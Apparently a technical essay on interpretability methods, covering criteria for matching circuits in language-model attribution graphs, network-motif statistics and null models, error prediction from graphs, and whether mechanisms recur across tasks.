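Under the loosest criterion, two circuits match if one short program describes both, whatever parts carry it out. The analyst writes down the program with its intermediate values, changes the prompts, and checks whether the model's outputs change as the program predicts. The analyst then looks for each intermediate value anywhere in the model, whether in features, neurons or attention heads, and swaps it. The score is the share of these n tests on which the model and the program agree:

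agreement = (number of tests with the same output) / n.

Without the swaps, this would test only whether two circuits compute the same function. Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, but when a user asks how it got 95, it describes adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Both methods give 95, so researchers can't tell them apart from the outputs alone. But the carrying method has to produce a carried 1, so researchers can look for that value inside the model and try to change it.

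A program that passes may not be the only one that fits. Sheng and Fu cite research on causal abstraction showing that one network can have several valid higher-level descriptions. A program can also be so coarse that it covers circuits that behave differently in untested cases.

### Two pairs under all five criteria

The table applies the criteria to the Dallas and Oakland lookups and to Haiku's two kinds of refusal. Nobody has published all the measurements needed, so some verdicts are provisional.

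| Criterion | Dallas and Oakland | Unknown name and harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Same features and edges | No, although some features are probably shared | No, although both involve features for the chat format |
| Same labels | No, with 3 of 9 labels in common | No with specific labels, yes if both are labelled "refusal" |
| Same shape and signs | Yes | No, but only a contrasting prompt shows it |
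| Same response to interventions | Probably | Undecided |
| Same algorithm | Yes | Yes, if the program is coarse enough |

The two lookup graphs each have six main supernodes. They share the ones for "state", "capital" and capitals in general, but differ in the ones for the city, the state's name and the answer. An analyst who labeled those three "city", "state's name" and "answer" would find a perfect match, so whether the labels match for this pair depends entirely on which labels the analyst chooses.

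The response test is only half complete for Haiku because the published swaps all start from Dallas, and none replaces California with Texas on the Oakland prompt. Birardi and Paulo tested swaps between all pairs of states in both directions in Gemma-2-2B, and most worked, which makes a match in Haiku likely.

The refusals show why the shape test needs a contrasting prompt. In the Batkin and bleach graphs, both refusals look like chains of positive edges with some input from the chat format. The negative edges that make one of them a default appear only when the researchers trace the "can't answer" features on the question about Michael Jordan.

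Existing interventions don't distinguish the two refusals either, since suppressing the "unknown name" features ends one and suppressing the signal of harm ends the other. A better test would remove all evidence about the name or the harm and leave only the chat format. A default refusal should then stay active, while a triggered one should switch off. For names, this would mean setting both the "known answer" and "unknown name" features to zero, which nobody appears to have done.

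The two refusals are hard to tell apart as programs because both fit the rule "if the request fails a check, apologise; otherwise, answer". They should differ only when the check itself malfunctions.

### How many motifs there are

The four graphs in this comparison contain four motifs if matching subgraphs must have the same features or the same specific labels. They contain three if subgraphs only need the same shape and signs, and two if they only need the same algorithm. The two algorithms are a chain of lookups and a conditional apology. The difference between these counts grows with the number of graphs. Graphs for all fifty state capitals would contain about fifty motifs under the strictest criterion and perhaps only one under the loosest.

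If similarity comes in degrees, analysts using the same criterion can still count different numbers of motifs. Rai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B lists of objects in boxes and asked what a certain box contained. They extracted eight circuits, one for each position of the correct object in the list. Circuits for neighbouring positions had edge similarities of 0.60 to 0.76, but those for the first and eighth positions had a similarity of 0.41. With a cut-off of 0.5, each circuit matches its neighbours, but the first and eighth don't match each other. An analyst who links matches in a chain finds one motif, while one who requires every pair in a motif to match finds at least two.

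Transfer between circuits can work in only one direction. The circuit for the first position preserved 93% of the model's performance on prompts about that position but 27% on prompts about the eighth. Rai and colleagues suggest that one-way transfer means either that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. A catalogue could list such pairs as a general motif and a special case, but should not list them as the same motif.

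*Mechanisms and natural kinds* (Craver 2009) argues that deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type is partly, and unavoidably, a matter of convention. As *In Response to Craver* (2016) summarises the argument, a description that is too abstract hides real differences, while one that is too detailed makes every mechanism its own kind. No fact about nature determines the right level of detail, so the choice depends on what people want to use the classification for. A researcher who only wants to know when users will see an apology can merge Haiku's two refusals, but one who wants to predict what happens when the model misses the evidence should keep them apart.

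Craver similarly argues that where a mechanism ends depends on the phenomenon researchers want to explain, because its parts are whatever is relevant to that phenomenon. An analyst explaining why Haiku outputs "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" can ignore the features that promote capitals in general, since they support both answers, but needs those features to explain why Haiku outputs a capital at all.

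People choose the criterion for a match, but whether two circuits meet it is a fact about the model that they can get wrong, so catalogues aren't arbitrary. For a general catalogue, the best working definition is probably that two subgraphs share the same shape and edge signs, checked on a contrasting prompt and confirmed by matched interventions. Requiring the same features would rule out nearly all recurrence across subjects, and comparing only algorithms would put defaults and triggers in the same category.

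### Motifs that fit every computation

Levy and Bechtel (2013) argue in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* that a pattern can explain a system's behaviour without specifying what the system's parts are. When the behaviour depends on how the parts are connected, researchers can use tools such as graph theory to work out how any system connected that way will behave. Levy and Bechtel's example comes from research on network motifs in biology.

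The coherent feedforward loop is a well-known case of this kind. If the target gene needs both the direct and the indirect input, it switches on only after the signal has lasted for a while, but switches off as soon as the signal stops. The explanation applies to any genes connected this way, but it depends on timing and on the target needing both inputs.

The Dallas graph contains a similar loop, but the model computes each feature once per token, so the loop can't delay anything in the same sense, and it isn't clear that either route needs the other. The similar shape alone is not enough for the biological explanation to apply to the model. The default circuit is a better candidate for Levy and Bechtel's kind of explanation, because the signs of its connections alone imply that the response will appear whenever evidence is missing, whatever the subject.

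A sceptic can object that people can always find a motif by describing computations abstractly enough. "The input activates intermediate features, which promote an output" and "several influences combine" both fit almost every attribution graph. Motifs this general could have a prevalence close to 100%, but readers would learn nothing about the model from them.

A useful category supports predictions. An analyst who recognises part of a default circuit can predict that some active feature is suppressing a specific response, and that removing this feature will allow the response. The claim that inputs lead to outputs supports no such prediction. Machamer and colleagues describe schemas as tools for making predictions and designing experiments, and analysts can judge the entries in a motif catalogue by the same standard.

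### A prediction test

The test needs new prompts, chosen by a fixed rule, that played no part in defining the motif.

1. Write down the motif's roles, the signs of its edges and the effect of one intervention, including its strength.
2. Trace a new prompt, but show the analyst or the software only part of the graph, such as the city and state features in a lookup.
3. If this part fits the motif, record a prediction of the missing roles and edges, and of the output that the intervention will produce.
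4. Reveal the rest of the graph and run the intervention in the original model.
5. Count the correct predictions and compare them with a baseline on the same prompts.

If h is the motif's success rate and b is the baseline's, a convenient score is

S = (h − b) / (1 − b).

The score is 1 if every prediction is correct, 0 if the motif does only as well as the baseline, and negative if it does worse. Predictions about the graph and about the intervention should have separate scores, because an analyst can identify the right features and still be wrong about their effect.

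The choice of baseline matters a great deal. Birardi and Paulo used two baselines for their interventions. The first replaced the labelled features with the same number of random features, distributed over layers in the same way. The second took the most influential features in the graph, regardless of their labels, adding them until their total influence matched that of the labelled set.

| Swaps | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features | S against the stronger baseline |
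|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between states | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% | 0.72 |
| Between books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.77 |

The results on books are a modest test of generalisation, because Birardi and Paulo developed their method on states and then applied it to books unchanged. The labelled groups had an advantage over random features, since the researchers tried up to seven combinations of labelled groups per swap but only three random sets. They also looked at the whole graph before intervening, so they didn't test whether anyone could predict a hidden part of it.

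These baselines show that the labelled features matter, but not that the motif improves the prediction. Anyone told that researchers will replace Texas with California can guess "Sacramento" without knowing about motifs. In a stricter baseline, a person or language model with no description of the motif predicts the result from the same prompt, partial graph and planned intervention. If they do equally well, the motif adds nothing to the prediction on that prompt.

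Suppose, with invented numbers, that predictions based on a motif are right on 26 of 40 new prompts and the uninformed predictor is right on 10. Then h is 0.65, b is 0.25 and S is about 0.53. Both are tested on the same prompts, so the most informative prompts are those where only one is right. If the motif-based prediction is right on 18 of these and the uninformed predictor is right on the other 2, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 2,500 tries.

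The same test can decide whether to split an entry. An analyst can predict how interventions will affect new refusals, first using a single motif for all refusals and then using separate motifs for defaults and triggers. The distinction belongs in the catalogue only if the separate motifs predict better. The analyst's interests still determine which predictions count, as Craver would expect, but the results then determine how finely to divide the motifs.

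A failed prediction doesn't always refute a motif. Machamer and colleagues note that the fault may lie in the experiment or in assumptions about the starting conditions. In a language model, a weak intervention or a missing feature could make a correct motif's prediction fail. But a plausible schema can also be wrong. Watson once proposed that RNA has holes whose shapes select the amino acids of a protein. This fitted the evidence that RNA was involved and explained how the amino acids could end up in order. Researchers then found that the RNA of ribosomes, where cells make proteins, is very similar in different species, so its holes could hardly account for such different proteins. An analyst compiling a catalogue can investigate each failure and revise the motif, but the failure still counts in the score, and the revised motif needs to be tested on new prompts.

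## Counting wiring patterns against chance

Comparing subgraphs by meaning requires someone to label each step. Biologists developed a way to find recurring patterns without labels, by counting small arrangements of edges. Software can do this for an attribution graph in seconds. It is harder to work out how many of these wiring patterns would appear by chance.

### The method from biology

Milo and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, compared networks as different as gene regulation in bacteria, food webs and electronic circuits. There are 13 ways to connect three nodes with directed edges. For each network, they counted every occurrence of each pattern, then counted again in randomised copies of the network. To make a copy, they repeatedly picked two edges, A→B and C→D, and swapped their targets to get A→D and C→B. Each node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing edges, but the arrangement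 becomes random. The score for a pattern is

Z = (observed count − mean count in the copies) / standard deviation in the copies.

Milo and colleagues called a pattern a network motif if fewer than 1% of the randomized copies, usually 1,000 of them, contained it at least as often as the real network. Their supplement adds two conditions. The pattern must occur at least four times with entirely separate nodes, and its count must exceed the random mean by more than 10%. The second condition helps because a trivial excess can have a high Z-score in a large network.

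The best-known result concerns the feedforward loop, in which a node X influences Z both directly and through a third node Y.

| Network | Feedforward loops | In randomised copies | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in *E. coli* | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| Gene regulation in yeast | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| One electronic logic chip | 424 | 2 ± 2 | 285 |

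Milo and colleagues found fewer feedforward loops in food webs than in randomised copies of those webs, perhaps because few predators also eat what their prey eat.

Each of a feedforward loop's three edges can be positive or negative, so there are eight types of loop. As Nandi, Chattopadhyay and Banik (2026) explain in *An information-theoretic perspective on feed-forward loop abundances in transcriptional networks*, a loop is coherent if its direct and indirect routes push the target in the same direction, and incoherent if they push in opposite directions. The sign of the indirect route is the product of the signs of its two edges.

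Lindsey and colleagues saw coherent loops in Claude 3.5 Haiku because shortcuts often run beside longer paths, as in the Dallas graph, where all three edges are positive. The two routes by which the Michael Jordan features suppress the "can't answer" features also form a coherent loop, since a positive edge followed by a negative one has a negative effect overall. A count that ignored signs, or only separated coherent loops from incoherent ones, would put the Dallas lookup and the suppressed "can't answer" default in the same category.

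### A count of 99 attribution graphs

A forum post from early 2026 applied this method to 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia. The forum's filter for machine-written text rejected the post, and its results are not reliable evidence about language models. The post is still a good worked example because its mistake is easy to make.

The graphs had between 24 and 433 nodes and covered tasks such as arithmetic, code and factual recall. The post compared each graph with 1,000 rewired copies. It found that feedforward loops were more common than chance in all 99 graphs, with a mean Z of 25.7. Simple chains, in which A leads to B and B leads to C, were more common than chance in 97% of the graphs. It also reported that patterns containing a two-way edge, where two nodes influence each other, were rarer than chance, most of them in nearly every graph.

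An attribution graph has no cycles, because influence runs only forwards through the layers. Any closed triple (three nodes all joined to one another) must therefore be a feedforward loop, in which the first node has edges to the other two and the second has an edge to the third. This is true whatever the model is computing.

The post gives the size of one graph, for a refused request about making a bomb, as 69 nodes and 876 edges. That is enough to calculate how many loops chance would produce. In a graph whose edges can run in any direction, there are 69 × 68 = 4,692 possible edges, so each exists with probability p = 876/4,692, or about 0.187. There are 69 × 68 × 67 = 314,364 ways to assign three nodes to the roles X, Y and Z. A feedforward loop needs three edges to be present and, in the usual count, the three reverse edges to be absent. (As Math Insight's *Evidence for additional structure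 in real networks* points out, a drawing of a pattern often leaves unclear whether the missing edges have to be missing.) The expected number is

314,364 × p³ × (1 − p)³ ≈ 1,100.

If the nodes have a fixed order and every edge runs forwards, only 2,346 edges are possible, and the same 876 edges fill them with probability 0.373. There are 52,394 sets of three nodes, and each becomes a feedforward loop whenever all three of its edges exist:

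52,394 × 0.373³ ≈ 2,700.

The table separates the two reasons for the increase.

| How the 876 edges are placed | Two-way pairs | Feedforward loops | Three-node cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, in any direction | 82 | 1,100 | 367 |
| At random, but never both ways between two nodes | 0 | 2,046 | 682 |
| At random, but always forwards | 0 | 2,728 | 0 |

Ruling out two-way edges nearly doubles the number of feedforward loops, because a two-way edge stops a triple of nodes from counting as one. Making all edges run forwards then turns the remaining cycles into feedforward loops too.

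The standard deviation for the first row is roughly 75, so an average graph from the last row would have a Z of about 22 when compared with graphs from the first. It would look far from random even though its edges are as random as the forward direction allows. The post reports a Z of 19.0 for the real graph of this size, but the two values aren't strictly comparable because the post's random graphs also keep each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges. That constraint narrows the gap, since early nodes then mostly send edges and late nodes mostly receive them, but it doesn't close it.

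According to the post, its random copies kept edges running from earlier to later layers, but its results contradict this. If the copies had no cycles, neither they nor the real graph would contain two-way edges. For any pattern with such edges, the observed count, the mean and the standard deviation would all be zero, and Z would be undefined. The post reports a mean Z of −15 to −17 for most of these patterns, which is possible only if the copies contained two-way edges. The original biological method would not have produced this result either, because Milo and colleagues preserved each node's number of two-way edges when they looked for three-node patterns.

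The same flaw undermines the post's claim that all kinds of task share a structural backbone. Only four of the 13 connected patterns can occur in a graph without cycles: the chain, the feedforward loop, one node with edges to two others, and two nodes with edges to a third. The other nine are missing from every attribution graph. If the faulty copies contain them, they will seem underrepresented in every task, and the profiles for different tasks will look alike even if the model handles the tasks in unrelated ways.

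Biologists had already run into this problem. In *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004) built artificial networks in which each new node was more likely to connect to nodes that already had many edges. The procedure didn't favour any three-node pattern. Yet feedforward loops were significantly more common than in randomised copies of the networks when all edges ran from older nodes to newer ones, and significantly rarer when edge directions were random.

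### What the random copies should keep

The random copies are a null model, which describes what the graph would look like if the pattern of interest had no special role. A good null model keeps everything else that could produce the pattern. For attribution graphs, that includes at least the following:

The edge swaps usually used to randomize a network preserve each node's number of edges but can create cycles, as Carstens points out in *Motifs in Directed Acyclic Networks* (2013). The simplest remedy is to reject any swap that would make an edge run backwards. Karrer and Newman define a random graph model for networks without cycles in *Random acyclic networks* (2009), and Carstens returned to the subject in *A uniform random graph model for directed acyclic networks* (2014). For an attribution graph, preserving the number of edges between each pair of layers is also worthwhile, since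 features may connect more often to nearby layers than to distant ones.

Features at one token position share a residual stream, while influence between positions has to pass through attention, so edges are probably denser within positions. This clustering alone creates more feedforward loops. If 300 forward edges are placed at random among 60 nodes, the expected number of feedforward loops is 167. If the nodes are split evenly among three positions and the 300 edges are placed only within positions, the expected number is 499. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues demonstrated the same effect with 900 nodes on a square grid, where nearby nodes were more likely to connect. This alone made three of the patterns that Milo and colleagues had found in the worm's neurons appear significantly common.

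Randomized copies of an attribution graph should preserve the number and kind of edges at each node. Token nodes and error nodes have only outgoing edges, output nodes have only incoming ones, and a few features connect to a large share of the graph. Preferably, the copies should also preserve the signs and weights of the edges. One way to do this is to keep each weight with its target node when swapping edges, so that the total input to every node stays the same.

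The pruning score counts every path to the output, so pruning probably favours nodes that have both a direct and an indirect route, as in a feedforward loop. Randomising a graph that has already been pruned does not account for this effect. The analyst should randomise the full graph, recalculate the influence scores, and prune each copy by the same rule as the original before counting patterns.

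If these restrictions allow swaps only between edges with the same layers and positions at both ends, a small graph may allow very few swaps, and the copies will be almost identical to the original. A Z near zero is then uninformative. Analysts can start with loose restrictions, add stricter ones one at a time, and report how the result changes. If an excess of loops disappears once the swaps preserve token positions, clustering by position is enough to explain it.

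*Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models* describes an alternative to shuffling edges, which is to fit a statistical model to the whole network, simulate new networks from it and compare their pattern counts with those of the real network. Such a model could include separate terms for the distance between layers, shared token positions and each node's tendency to form edges. An analyst could then test whether feedforward loops remain unusually common after accounting for these factors.

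Even with a sound null model, a single Z-score is a poor summary. In the forum post, Z-scores for feedforward loops rose strongly with the number of edges, so a high score partly reflected a large graph. The ratio of observed to expected counts is easier to interpret. Neither is a measure of how many separate computations there are, because the loops overlap heavily. In the random forward graph with 69 nodes, each edge belongs to about nine loops on average. Feature splitting inflates the count further.

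### The same wiring can behave differently

Even if a proper comparison found more feedforward loops than expected by chance, it wouldn't show what the loops are for. Biologists often treat a pattern's high frequency as evidence that evolution selected it for a specific function, as *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks* observes, but a pattern's wiring may not determine its function.

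Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, tested whether structure determines function in the bi-fan, a pattern in which two genes each regulate the same two other genes. They simulated five variants, using about 30 differential equations for the production and binding of molecules. Two variants had identical wiring, with only positive edges, but in one a target gene switched on only if both inputs were present, and in the other either input was enough. Another variant, which also had negative edges, passed its two inputs through to its two outputs. Ingram and colleagues concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour, and that predicting what it does requires measuring how strongly and how quickly its parts interact.

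*Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* reached a similar conclusion from a much larger study of nearly 17 million simplified three-gene circuits, in which each gene is either on or off. Each of the 104 possible wiring patterns could perform at least 12 functions, and 93 could perform more than a hundred.

The two main replies both change what counts as function. Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, examined general properties of how the same 104 patterns behave instead of their exact output. These properties included how a circuit's possible starting states divide among the states it finally settles into, and the variety of repeating cycles it can enter. Ahnert and Fink argue that wiring does determine these general properties.

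Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, trained each of the 4,096 possible networks of four artificial neurons on all 65,536 functions that turn four yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. The counts of three-node patterns in a network predicted almost perfectly what share of the functions it could learn. The number of connections and the numbers of two-node and three-node cycles alone gave most of this accuracy.

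This link between wiring and ability is impressive but helps little in reading attribution graphs. The most useful patterns were cycles, which these graphs can't contain. The counts also predict how many functions a network could learn after training, but an analyst looking at one graph wants to know which function the trained network carries out.

Nandi and colleagues try to explain why some types of feedforward loop are more common than others in bacteria and yeast. Their model measures how the direct and indirect routes reinforce or cancel each other's information about the input. With suitable settings, the size of this effect ranks the types in nearly the same order as their frequency. But they found the closest matches by searching for settings that reproduced the observed order, so these matches show only that the explanation is possible. They also acknowledge that some patterns may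 become common without being useful.

Ingram and colleagues' objection also applies to language models, but the missing measurements are much easier to get here, because in an attribution graph the analyst knows each edge's weight and each feature's threshold. A feature that activates when its total input exceeds 2 needs both of its input routes if each contributes 1.5, but only one if each contributes 3. If the routes begin at the same node, both cases are coherent feedforward loops, so a pattern count would treat them as identical. Recording whether each route is necessary on a given prompt would make the count more informative.

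### Predicting mistakes from a graph

Researchers can also test whether structure is informative by checking whether it predicts something else about the model, without asking what any single pattern does. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution graphs could reveal when a model makes a mistake in its written reasoning.

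The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a per-layer transcoder in place of each MLP. It worked step by step through logical expressions made of "true" and "false", arithmetic expressions, and word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. For the expressions, the researchers kept a step only if a larger language model and an automatic check agreed on whether it was correct. For the word problems, they used the larger model's labels alone. They discarded everything after the first mistake in a solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation based on a wrong number should count as correct.

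For each step, they traced a graph at its last token, pruned it, and summarised it with three groups of measurements:

- overall statistics, such as the number of active features and the probability of the most likely next token;
- statistics on the nodes, such as how active and influential the features are and which layers they belong to;
- statistics on the wiring, such as the density of edges, the length of paths from prompt to output, and whether a few nodes act as hubs.

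A standard classifier learned to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong. The table gives AUROC scores, the percentage of cases in which the classifier rates a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, and guessing would score 50.

| Training data for the classifier | Logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same task | 75.9 | 92.5 | 70.2 |
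| Logic only | – | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic only | 61.6 | – | 57.0 |
| Word problems only | 45.8 | 55.1 | – |
| All three tasks | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

Within a task, the graphs contain more information about mistakes than the other methods found in the model's output or internal activations. The result is especially strong for arithmetic. The method kept its advantage when the researchers compared expressions of the same length, so the greater difficulty of longer expressions doesn't fully explain the result.

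The scores are less impressive as a practical alarm because only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong. A threshold that catches 95% of the mistakes also flags 37% of the correct steps. Among 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of 120 mistakes and raise about 3,700 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific instrument and say that it takes too much computation for routine use.

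Error signatures carry over poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on word problems does little better than guessing on arithmetic, and no better on logic. Transfer between logic and arithmetic is better, perhaps because both involve simplifying expressions with brackets, but on arithmetic the transferred classifier still does worse than the best method that doesn't use graphs. The logic scores are imprecise because only 0.2% of the logic steps were wrong, which leaves about 50 mistakes in the test set.

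Training on all three tasks restores most of the performance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the signatures are distinct but compatible. A classifier can recover this performance without a signature common to the three tasks, by learning a separate rule for each task and recognising from the graph which rule to apply.

Leaving out the wiring statistics also lowered the scores the least. On arithmetic, the score fell from 92.5 to 90.9 without the wiring statistics, to 89.6 without the overall statistics, and to 88.3 without the node statistics. The groups overlap, so these drops understate what each could do by itself, and the study doesn't report a score for wiring alone. But the results give no reason to think that the graph's shape matters more than which features are active and how strongly.

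Some of the signal was present before the model wrote the step. Tracing the graph at the end of the previous step instead gave scores of 68.7 for logic, 86.0 for arithmetic and 70.3 for word problems. So the graphs may partly show that a difficult step is coming or that the model is about to choose the wrong operation, as well as a calculation going wrong.

Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers traced the error to a highly active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set this feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another mistake by amplifying a feature that was too weak. Both repairs depended on knowing what a feature stood for, which a count of wiring patterns doesn't show.

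The study did not count feedforward loops or any other three-node pattern, so it is unknown whether such counts would help the classifier. Researchers could compare the counts in each graph with those in random copies that preserve layers and token positions, add the results to the classifier, and see whether its scores improve on a task that was not in the training data.

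## Testing whether motifs cut across human tasks

The error signatures that Zhao and colleagues found in attribution graphs transferred poorly between tasks, so some internal patterns follow the tasks people define. If every motif did, a catalogue of motifs would add little to a list of task circuits. The claim that motifs cut across tasks means both that a model uses several mechanisms for one task and that it uses one mechanism for several tasks. Either can be true without the other. A model could have three methods for adding numbers and use them for nothing else, or have a single lookup method that it applies to capitals, authors and painters.

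There is fairly good evidence that models use several mechanisms within one task. The evidence that they use one mechanism across several tasks consists mostly of examples, and when researchers grouped prompts by the model's internal patterns, no group contained prompts from more than one task.

### A table of motifs against tasks

Suppose analysts trace 50 graphs for each of two tasks and find a motif in 40 of the first task's graphs and 25 of the second's.

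| | Task A | Task B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif present | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Motif absent | 10 | 25 | 35 |

Mutual information measures how much knowing the task reduces uncertainty about whether the motif is present. In bits, it is

I(M; T) = Σ p(m, t) · log₂[ p(m, t) / (p(m) · p(t)) ],

where p(m, t) is the share of all graphs in one cell of the table, and p(m) and p(t) are the shares in that cell's row and column. The first cell contributes 0.40 × log₂[0.40 / (0.65 × 0.50)], or 0.120. The others contribute −0.095, −0.081 and 0.129, for a total of about 0.07 bits. If the motif appeared in every graph of one task and none of the other, the total would be 1 bit.

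A difference as large as 40 against 25 would arise by chance only about twice in 1,000 times, so the motif is more common in task A. But someone who saw the motif in a graph and guessed task A would be right only 62% of the time. The motif therefore cuts across the two tasks, although its frequency depends on the task.

Low mutual information can also have uninteresting causes. A motif scores zero if it is present in every graph or in none, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing the motif's prevalence. Differences in readability can artificially raise the score. Suppose the motif is in 40 of 50 graphs for each task, but analysts can read only half of the task B graphs and count the rest as lacking it. They will find the motif in 40 task A graphs and 20 task B graphs, which gives 0.12 bits when the true value is zero.

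Small samples raise the score too. With r rows, c columns and n graphs, unrelated labels give an average of roughly

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2n · ln 2) bits.

This is only 0.007 for the table above, but 0.09 for a table of 8 mechanisms and 10 tasks filled from 500 graphs. Analysts can correct for it by shuffling the task labels many times and subtracting the average score of the shuffled tables.

Even with a perfect estimate, separating the two parts of the claim requires two more quantities. Here M stands for the main mechanism in each graph instead of the presence of one motif. H(M given T) is the uncertainty about the mechanism that remains after learning the task, and H(T given M) is the uncertainty about the task that remains after learning the mechanism. The table shows both for two equally common tasks.

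| How the model works | H(M given T) | H(T given M) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism for each task | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two mechanisms for each task, none shared | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One mechanism for both tasks | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The same two mechanisms for both tasks, equally often | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Mutual information is equally high whether each task has one mechanism of its own or two. A catalogue should report all three numbers, because mutual information alone can't distinguish these cases.

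### One task, several mechanisms

A task circuit is an average over a dataset, so it can combine several mechanisms without any sign of this in the result. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing 300 addition problems with 300 of their prompts about objects in boxes and extracting a single circuit for the whole mixture from Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit consists of 5% of the model's connections. In the table, a faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with everything ablated.

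| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works for the other task, but the mixed circuit works for both. Of its connections, 28% also belong to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the boxes circuit, and 2% to neither. The mixed circuit is largely two circuits joined together, which can't be inferred from its faithfulness. This effect is common, but with a cruder extraction method it was absent in two of nine task pairs. In one of those pairs, the mixed circuit preserved most of the addition behavior (0.71) but almost none of the boxes behavior (0.08).

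Tests by Rai and colleagues suggest that the same thing happens inside datasets that people regard as one task, though the results differ greatly between tasks. They took 136 pairs of task variants and tested each variant's circuit on the other. In the name task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the sequence task, it continues a repeated list of names.

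| Task | Both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |

About three quarters of the pairs come from the boxes task, so the overall figures mostly reflect that task. Rai and colleagues also used a strict criterion for failure, counting a transfer as failed whenever a circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than resampling noise. This noise was very small for addition. The two one-way results for addition involve losses of only about 3 percentage points, which is weak evidence of a different mechanism.

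The seven pairs whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction are better evidence. In all three models tested, this happened when "Person X" and "Person Y" replaced names such as Mary and John. In GPT-2 Small, faithfulness fell by 27 points in one direction and 13 in the other. Three of the remaining pairs compare the last of eight boxes with an earlier one. Even these circuits are much more similar than chance, with edge similarities of 0.30 to 0.48, compared with 0.03 for two random sets of connections and 0.58 for circuits extracted from two halves of the same dataset.

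So a single human task can involve more than one mechanism, but counting all 93 pairs without two-way transfer as examples overstates how often this happens. The circuits in many of those pairs probably share most of a mechanism and differ in some of its parts.

### Families of circuits for the name task

Instead of extracting a circuit for each dataset, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced one for each prompt. Their method explains why each attention head attends where it does, which an attribution graph leaves out. Before normalisation, a head's attention from token d to token s is

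x(d)ᵀ · Ω · x(s) = Σ σₖ · (x(d) · uₖ) · (vₖ · x(s)),

where x is the residual stream at a token and Ω is a matrix of the head's weights. The right-hand side splits Ω into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, with strengths σₖ. Franco and colleagues call whatever an earlier component writes along one of these directions a signal. They remove the most influential signals one by one until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. The signals they had to remove are the edges of the circuit, and they repeat the procedure for the attention heads that sent those signals.

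They then grouped the circuits for the name task by how many signals they share, without using information about the prompts' format. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two families, depending on whether the giver or the recipient comes first. In Pythia-160M, they fell into more and smaller families that followed the wording, such as whether a sentence opens with "While" or "Then". People would call all of these prompts one task, but their circuits group differently in the two models.

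The two families in GPT-2 share many signals but differ in which signals reach one important attention head, which copies the recipient's name to the output. When the recipient comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and the copying head attends to the marked name. When the recipient comes first, this mark would pick out the wrong person, and the copying head relies on more general cues about parallel or repeated structure. A catalogue that listed only the copying head would miss this difference and count the two cases as one mechanism.

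Rai and colleagues tested the same change of order in the same model. The circuit for prompts with the giver first scored 0.55 on the opposite order, almost as high as that order's own circuit (0.59). The circuit for the opposite order scored 0.52 on giver-first prompts, compared with 0.85 for the giver-first circuit. These results fit two overlapping mechanisms better than two separate ones, and they agree with the mixture of shared and distinct signals that Franco and colleagues found.

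There are two reasons to be cautious about the families. First, the prompts came from two name orders and 15 wordings, so the clear divisions may partly reflect the templates, and more varied text might produce a continuum. Second, a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and many failed a test of whether they fitted the signal's strongest contexts better than random ones. The pass rate was 63% in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

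### One mechanism, several tasks

Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku provides the most varied examples of reuse. Lindsey and colleagues looked for texts that activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. One is a table of astronomical measurements in which earlier observations lasted 38 or 39 minutes. When an observation starts at minute 6, the model predicts that it ends at minute 45. Another is a financial table in which costs rise by a regular amount each month. A third is the *Polymer* citation, the only one of the three where the researchers confirmed the feature's role by swapping it.

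People would file these texts under astronomy, accounting and bibliography, so the feature crosses human categories. But the researchers started from texts on which the feature is active. Their sample shows how varied the tasks are when the feature is present. It does not show how often Haiku uses the feature when a citation requires addition. Filling in a table of motifs against tasks would require a random sample of citations, including those on which the feature is inactive.

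The computations for these texts share one step but may otherwise differ. Haiku first has to recognise that it should add, and then find the right numbers. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model does this across such different material.

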